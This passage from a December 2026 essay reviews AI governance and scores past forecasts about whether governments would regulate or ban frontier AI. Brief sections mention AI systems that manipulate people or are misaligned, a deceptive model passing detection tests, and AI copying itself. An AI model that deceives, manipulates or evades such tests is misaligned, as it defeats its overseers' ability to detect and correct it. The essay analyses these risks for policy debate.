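A worldwide ban would also depend on countries that don't build the most capable models, since a company could move its researchers or chips there. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules in 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They read laws, guidance and strategies one provision at a time, looking for risk assessments, model evaluations, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded which rules they had confirmed were missing.

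By the end of July, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of those four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of them had a binding rule that required developers to evaluate their models. Many had set up bodies to test AI, but almost none of those bodies could act on what they found.

The prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to cover uses of an AI system as its capabilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that rules on use can be enforced only after harm occurs. A ban on research would have to work much earlier, when there is no victim to complain. A complete prohibition can be particularly hard to police, because nobody applies for a licence or files routine reports on work that is never allowed, so officials have no paperwork in which to spot a problem.

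Schwab and colleagues argue that these countries can fill many of the gaps at home before there is an international agreement on which capabilities to ban. A country that already had a capable regulator could then start enforcing a later treaty sooner. But Anton Leicht, a critic whose views they discuss, thinks such countries have little influence over American developers and should concentrate on how people deploy models.

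Leicht is probably right about most of them, but a few could do a lot to help or obstruct a ban because of their place in the chip industry. The Dutch government can stop ASML from exporting its most advanced machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. MIRI's proposed council could admit states like these for this reason.

### The Red Lines call and the United Nations

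In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on strongly enforced limits that AI must never cross. These limits would be narrower than a research ban. For example, they could prohibit giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human approval.

Governments have made no such agreement, with only weeks left before the deadline. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions comes closest, but it involves only two countries and has no enforcement. The deadline was always ambitious, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate. Schwab and colleagues summarise work by researchers at the think tank Chatham House, who think meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis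 that crosses borders. The July break-in at Hugging Face evidently wasn't serious enough to prompt that coordination.

The UN Security Council could in principle act faster than a treaty conference. In 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, without waiting for each country to ratify anything. A similar resolution could make every country outlaw research towards superintelligence. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could extend a ban to other countries only after both had accepted one themselves.

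## Which forecasters expected regulation, and what happened

No government has forbidden work towards superintelligence, but several now regulate the companies that do it. Forecasters who wrote about AI risk from 2021 onwards disagreed about whether governments would act. Some treated regulation and a ban as one question, though a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

### How much effort would a ban take?

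In September 2021, as part of a longer exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tried to estimate how much governments would have to do to carry out various AI measures. For each measure, he asked how seriously leaders would have to take the danger, and how powerful and competent they would have to be to make a difference. He combined the answers into one rough quantity, the "amount of competent power applied", and compared it with past efforts, mainly by the United States, which he listed roughly from smallest to largest. He matched three of these efforts to AI measures, including a joint project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks).

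| Past effort | Ngo's notes | AI measure needing about as much |
|---|---|---|
| Banning chemical and biological weapons | | US and China stop any other country from leading in AI |
| COVID | Vaccines, lockdowns, mask mandates | |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | | |
| International Space Station | Cost the US about $75 billion | |
| Climate change | Over $154 billion of US spending, "not very effectively" | US and China enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy |
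| Project Apollo | $156 billion; 400,000 people at its peak | US and China build AGI together |
| First World War | | |
| Second World War | | |

Ngo called the three placements "wild speculations". He thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as into COVID, and possibly, but not probably, as much as into climate change. He had placed the ban on highly autonomous AI at the climate change level, which meant he didn't expect one. He concluded that the measures needed too much effort to justify his earlier optimism about governments, and he raised his estimate of the risk.

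Yudkowsky rejected the first placement as "wholly false". He thought that stopping other countries from leading in AI would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, because the United States would have to threaten its own allies with military action. Governments would have to close chip factories and ban existing clusters in many countries that profited from them. He wrote that only an effort like the Second World War would start to gain much time, and that nobody would attempt anything close to that before the world ended.

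Yudkowsky thought chemical weapons were a poor comparison for AI because people found them horrible and nobody made much money from the equipment used to make them. He compared an AI ban to banning advanced metal-forging techniques so that nobody could get ahead of the United States and China in making aircraft.

Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the chemical weapons ban, which states accepted partly because the weapons had little military use. He also pointed out that the biological weapons ban had failed to stop the Soviet Union. But he thought the comparison with metal forging was too pessimistic, because metal forging is cheap and done all over the world, while the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain. Control of that chain would make a ban vastly easier if dangerous AI needed a lot of compute, but a ban would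 be even harder if it needed very little.

This argument partly persuaded Yudkowsky. Nine days after his first comments, he wrote that a lock on AI chips might need only a First World War level of cooperation. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, perhaps with older manufacturing methods, and that firing missiles at their new factories would again mean attacking former allies. Shulman guessed that if the world lost ASML and its suppliers, rebuilding them would take between two and ten years, which Yudkowsky found reasonable.

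Shulman's contribution has held up best. MIRI later built its draft treaty around tracking chips, and the main uncertainty is still how much compute dangerous AI needs.

Yudkowsky also found it strange that Ngo ranked a joint US–Chinese project as harder to achieve than measures that bind other countries. He argued that two governments can agree to a joint project on their own, while coordination gets harder with every country added and every government that dislikes the goal. Ngo's ranking is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's objection suggests, because rivals who build something together have to share their secrets. Ngo mentioned that President Kennedy had offered the Soviet Union a joint moon mission and that Khrushchev reportedly came close to accepting, though Ngo wasn't sure the report was reliable.

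### Would warning signs make people act?

Ngo expected governments to do more as researchers found more convincing examples of AI systems pursuing goals their developers hadn't intended. He also thought that problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer, and that this was a key reason so many past predictions of doom had failed.

In November 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed what might happen after such a warning (*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*). Shah expected people to coordinate to avoid at least the riskiest projects. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose AI starts trying to manipulate people. In his scenario, there is an "enormous fuss", and the staff recognise the behaviour as a warning sign. They can train away the visible behaviour but not its cause, and other companies keep getting closer to building the same thing.

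The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports parts of both accounts. The employees' letter and Anthropic's postponed training run show that the industry didn't ignore the warning. But Lifland expects the postponement to gain only a few days, and until researchers solve alignment, companies can do little more than suppress the symptoms of misalignment.

### Was policy worth trying?

In 2022, people who worried about AI were still arguing about whether policy could work. In one online debate, optimists pointed out that AI safety requires sacrifices from only a few companies, unlike COVID and climate policies, which affect everyone. If a dangerous system cost more than $1 billion to build, fewer than 20 Western firms could probably attempt it, and they would have good reason to report each other for cheating. One participant thought serious policy efforts were more likely than not to succeed.

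The sceptics asked what the law would say. If a government office had to approve every program, it would need staff who could tell dangerous code from harmless code. If the law only forbade AI that murders people, it would add little, because murder is already illegal and the worrying case is a developer who sincerely believes the program is safe. One sceptic thought a limit on compute had a better chance than a rule about ideas.

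The sceptics were largely right that a ban would be hard to draft, as the vague list of precursors in the American superintelligence bill shows. But drafting hasn't been the main obstacle, since Congress hasn't got as far as debating the wording.

Another sceptic challenged the optimists to get gain-of-function research banned first, as an easier case. One person expected a ban but thought it might take fifty years. The US government banned the research four years later, though only for federally funded work. This partly supports the optimists, but virologists had no trillion-dollar industry to defend them, and a pandemic that many people blame on a laboratory leak had drawn public attention to their work.

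### Grace's case for trying to slow AI down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued that slowing AI development deserved serious thought, but she didn't predict that governments would act. She complained that people who accepted enormous difficulties in making superintelligence safe gave up at once when the difficulties were political.

Grace's main evidence is that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with quite different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty. Grace thinks the same could happen with AI, because no government wants to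 lose power to machines.

These examples show that a technology's economic value doesn't guarantee its development. Like the biological bans, they are weaker evidence about AI because most of the restrictions came before there was a large industry to resist them. Nuclear power is the best counterexample, since governments tightened the rules on companies that had already built reactors.

Grace quotes AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who made the contrary prediction that attempts to slow research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected that such attempts would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that many AI researchers take the danger seriously themselves, and that the median researcher in surveys put the chance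 of human extinction at 5–10%.

Byrnes has been right so far that regulation wouldn't slow research much. His prediction about researchers looks mostly wrong, given how many of them signed the call for tools to pace development. That prediction might still come true if Congress passed a law that threatened researchers with prison.

Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most important heads of AI laboratories would be enough for "a decent slow-down". Several of them now sound convinced in public, but their actions fall well short of that. Grace might answer that fewer than ten are convinced, or that the convinced ones don't care enough. But even a convinced company head has competitors and shareholders, and Grace probably underestimated how much they matter.

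### Barnett's prediction of regulation by default

Matthew Barnett made the clearest early prediction that governments would regulate AI heavily, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023). He criticised what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society would hardly react to AI until it was too late.

In a story by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI model helps someone create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected that people already understand oil spills and don't expect them to get worse every year, so they would react much more strongly to AI. Barnett thought events in 2023 supported Schubert. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted a summit, and leading scientists had warned of extinction, all before AI had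 done much harm.

Barnett expected the rules to become stricter and broader as AI became more capable and people grew more afraid of losing control of it. He thought this would happen even if AI risk specialists did nothing, so they should concentrate on making the rules sensible. He assumed that AI would improve visibly over several years. In the older picture, which Yudkowsky had described in 2011, a small team in a basement has an AI that suddenly becomes able to reprogram itself, and a government would have no reason to regulate that team until the last moment.

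Barnett was right about this part. AI has improved in public, in products that hundreds of millions of people use, and politicians have noticed.

Barnett disagreed with Grace about badly informed regulation. Grace thought it would still slow AI down, since obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work. Barnett worried that it would do great harm for little benefit. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the person didn't infringe copyright. Some people think the law discouraged research on cryptography and so made computers less secure. If they are right, the example partly supports Grace, because a vague law did deter research, but it also supports Barnett, because that research was useful.

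He opposed a research ban and didn't predict one. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes him as saying that an indefinite pause would probably require "a worldwide police state". So AI laws are evidence for his forecast, but not that governments will stop the research.

### Putting numbers on regulation and a pause

Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He wrote a question on the prediction site Manifold to make this more precise. His examples of a sensible requirement included:

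- testing a model in a simulation to see how it behaves;
- altering its weights to make it "drunk", then interrogating it;
- using a second model as a lie detector;
- examining its internal workings for hidden motives;
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the others.

Barnett was responding to Oliver Habryka, who doubted that regulators would adopt any tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool. Both forecasts could be right, because a law could require all five methods, which would satisfy Barnett's question. A sufficiently capable deceptive model might still pass every test, and Barnett said he wasn't claiming the methods were foolproof.

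Rules passed by the 2035 deadline may also come too late to be useful. In July 2026, the community on Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. But the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey last spring expected AGI in 2050, using a more demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. If the Metaculus date is right, Barnett could win his bet with rules that arrive two years after they were most needed, while the Institute's date would give regulators 15 years to improve them.

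Forecasts of a lasting pause are much lower. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that humanity avoids building AGI for a very long time at more than 1%, and at less than 10% assuming that AGI isn't very hard to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. This is one person's judgement. It is compatible with Barnett's 60–90%, because someone could expect strict testing rules by 2035 and still give a permanent halt a one in twenty chance.

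### What AI 2027 assumed about governments

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives Congress almost no role. The White House works closely with the leading AI company and worries mainly about China, which steals one of the company's models. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that the company's newest AI appears to be misaligned. The public is furious, and the government responds by setting up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders.

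The committee then decides whether to slow down. In one ending, it keeps racing, and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company returns to safer models, and the president uses emergency powers to give the company most of its American rivals' computing capacity. Neither ending includes a law that forbids a kind of research.

The real government has so far behaved much as it does in the scenario, preferring arrangements with companies to legislation. However, the warning came more than a year earlier than in the scenario, and OpenAI itself disclosed it, not a whistleblower. The scenario is not quite a forecast, since it describes one plausible course of events in detail, so it would be unfair to mark every detail right or wrong.

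### The laws that passed

California came closest to restricting frontier development in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to write a safety plan and create a way to shut the model down. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

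A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It makes large AI companies publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

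| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Can officials forbid research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Safety plan and shutdown method before training; no release of unreasonably risky models | No, but it set conditions on training |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Apply since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | No |
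| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety procedures; report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety procedures; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | No |

The European Union has the strongest powers on this list. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers could make a dangerous model unprofitable in Europe, but they don't let officials stop a company from researching the next one.

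Contrary to Barnett's forecast, regulation has not become steadily stricter. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027 or later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. California's legislature had to pass a weaker bill to get its governor's approval.

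*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, another early forecast, predicted that professionals who feared for their jobs would press for bans on AI in certain occupations, more licensing, liability for developers, and laws to protect children. Some of this has happened. Illinois, for example, banned AI therapy in 2025, although licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work. Such laws may protect patients as well as therapists' incomes, so they don't prove a protectionist motive. They restrict how people use AI but don't restrict research.

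### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

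The accord doesn't count as regulation in Barnett's sense, but it is evidence of how far this government will go. Trump had rejected new guardrails earlier that month, so even a voluntary agreement was a change. But the companies could sign it without giving up any research, and a company that objected to an auditor could leave without paying a fine.

An accord like this could help a later law by giving officials and auditors some experience of how the companies work. It could also make a law less likely, if politicians can say they have already dealt with the problem.

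### How the forecasts have done

| Forecast | Date | What would count | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo: as much competent effort on AI risk as on COVID | 2021 | Emergency measures on a similar scale | Not yet, but he set no deadline |
| Yudkowsky: no effort near the scale of a world war | 2021 | Such an effort would prove him wrong | Right so far |
| Yudkowsky: no vast shift in popular and elite opinion against AI | 2021 | Most voters and leaders turning against it | Partly wrong about voters, mostly right about leaders |
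| Byrnes: regulation would fail to slow research and would alienate researchers | By 2022 | A law that slows research; researchers' reactions | Right so far on the first part, mostly wrong on the second |
| Matthew Barnett: substantial regulation by default | 2023 | Binding safety rules for the most powerful models | Right about the EU and two large states, wrong so far about Congress |
| Matthew Barnett: US rules on uncovering deception, 60–90% | 2023 | Adoption before 2035 | Open |
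| *AI 2027*: the White House works through companies rather than Congress | 2025 | Events up to late 2027 | Right so far |
| *Bostrom Goes Unheard*: under 10% for a lasting halt | 2023 | No AGI for decades | Open; no government has ordered a halt |

Yudkowsky's forecasts are hard to score fairly. He said governments wouldn't make a sufficient effort "before the world ends", so events could prove him wrong, but nobody would survive to confirm he was right. The shift in opinion is a better test. The Future of Life Institute's poll found a lot of opposition to the technology he feared, although that isn't opposition to AI in general.

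Barnett's forecast is hard to test against the state laws because he predicted regulation "by default", without a special effort by people worried about AI risk, and those people did make an effort. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, co-sponsored SB 1047, and the campaign group Encode co-sponsored SB 53. The state laws therefore show that politicians will regulate AI when campaigners push them, but not whether they would have done so anyway. The EU's law is better evidence for Barnett's forecast, since the Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and five months before Ngo drew up his list.

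### Why governments regulated but didn't ban

The laws that passed placed a relatively small burden on AI companies. Most large developers already published safety procedures, so SB 53 mainly kept them from quietly stopping. A research ban would take away much of what their investors have paid for. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it alone raised more than the United States spent on the International Space Station, by Ngo's figure.

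One of the sceptics pointed out in 2022 that a few companies with a lot to lose can outweigh a large public with only a mild preference. In August 2025 Silicon Valley investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Trump, too, has been reluctant to accept rules that would hurt the value of AI companies.

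The industry sometimes loses, as it did in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The companies are also divided. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

The break-in at Hugging Face has changed what people say more than what the law requires. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules all came before it. The employees' letter, Amodei's proposals, the superintelligence bills and the accord came afterwards, and none of them has yet become binding law. This fits both Ngo's view that concrete examples strengthen the arguments and Yudkowsky's view that a fuss need not lead to a solution.

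Five months is a short time to judge between them. California took a year to replace a vetoed bill with a weaker one, and the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act and another two to begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Even if the break-in eventually leads to a strict law, legislators working at their usual speed would not have finished it by now.
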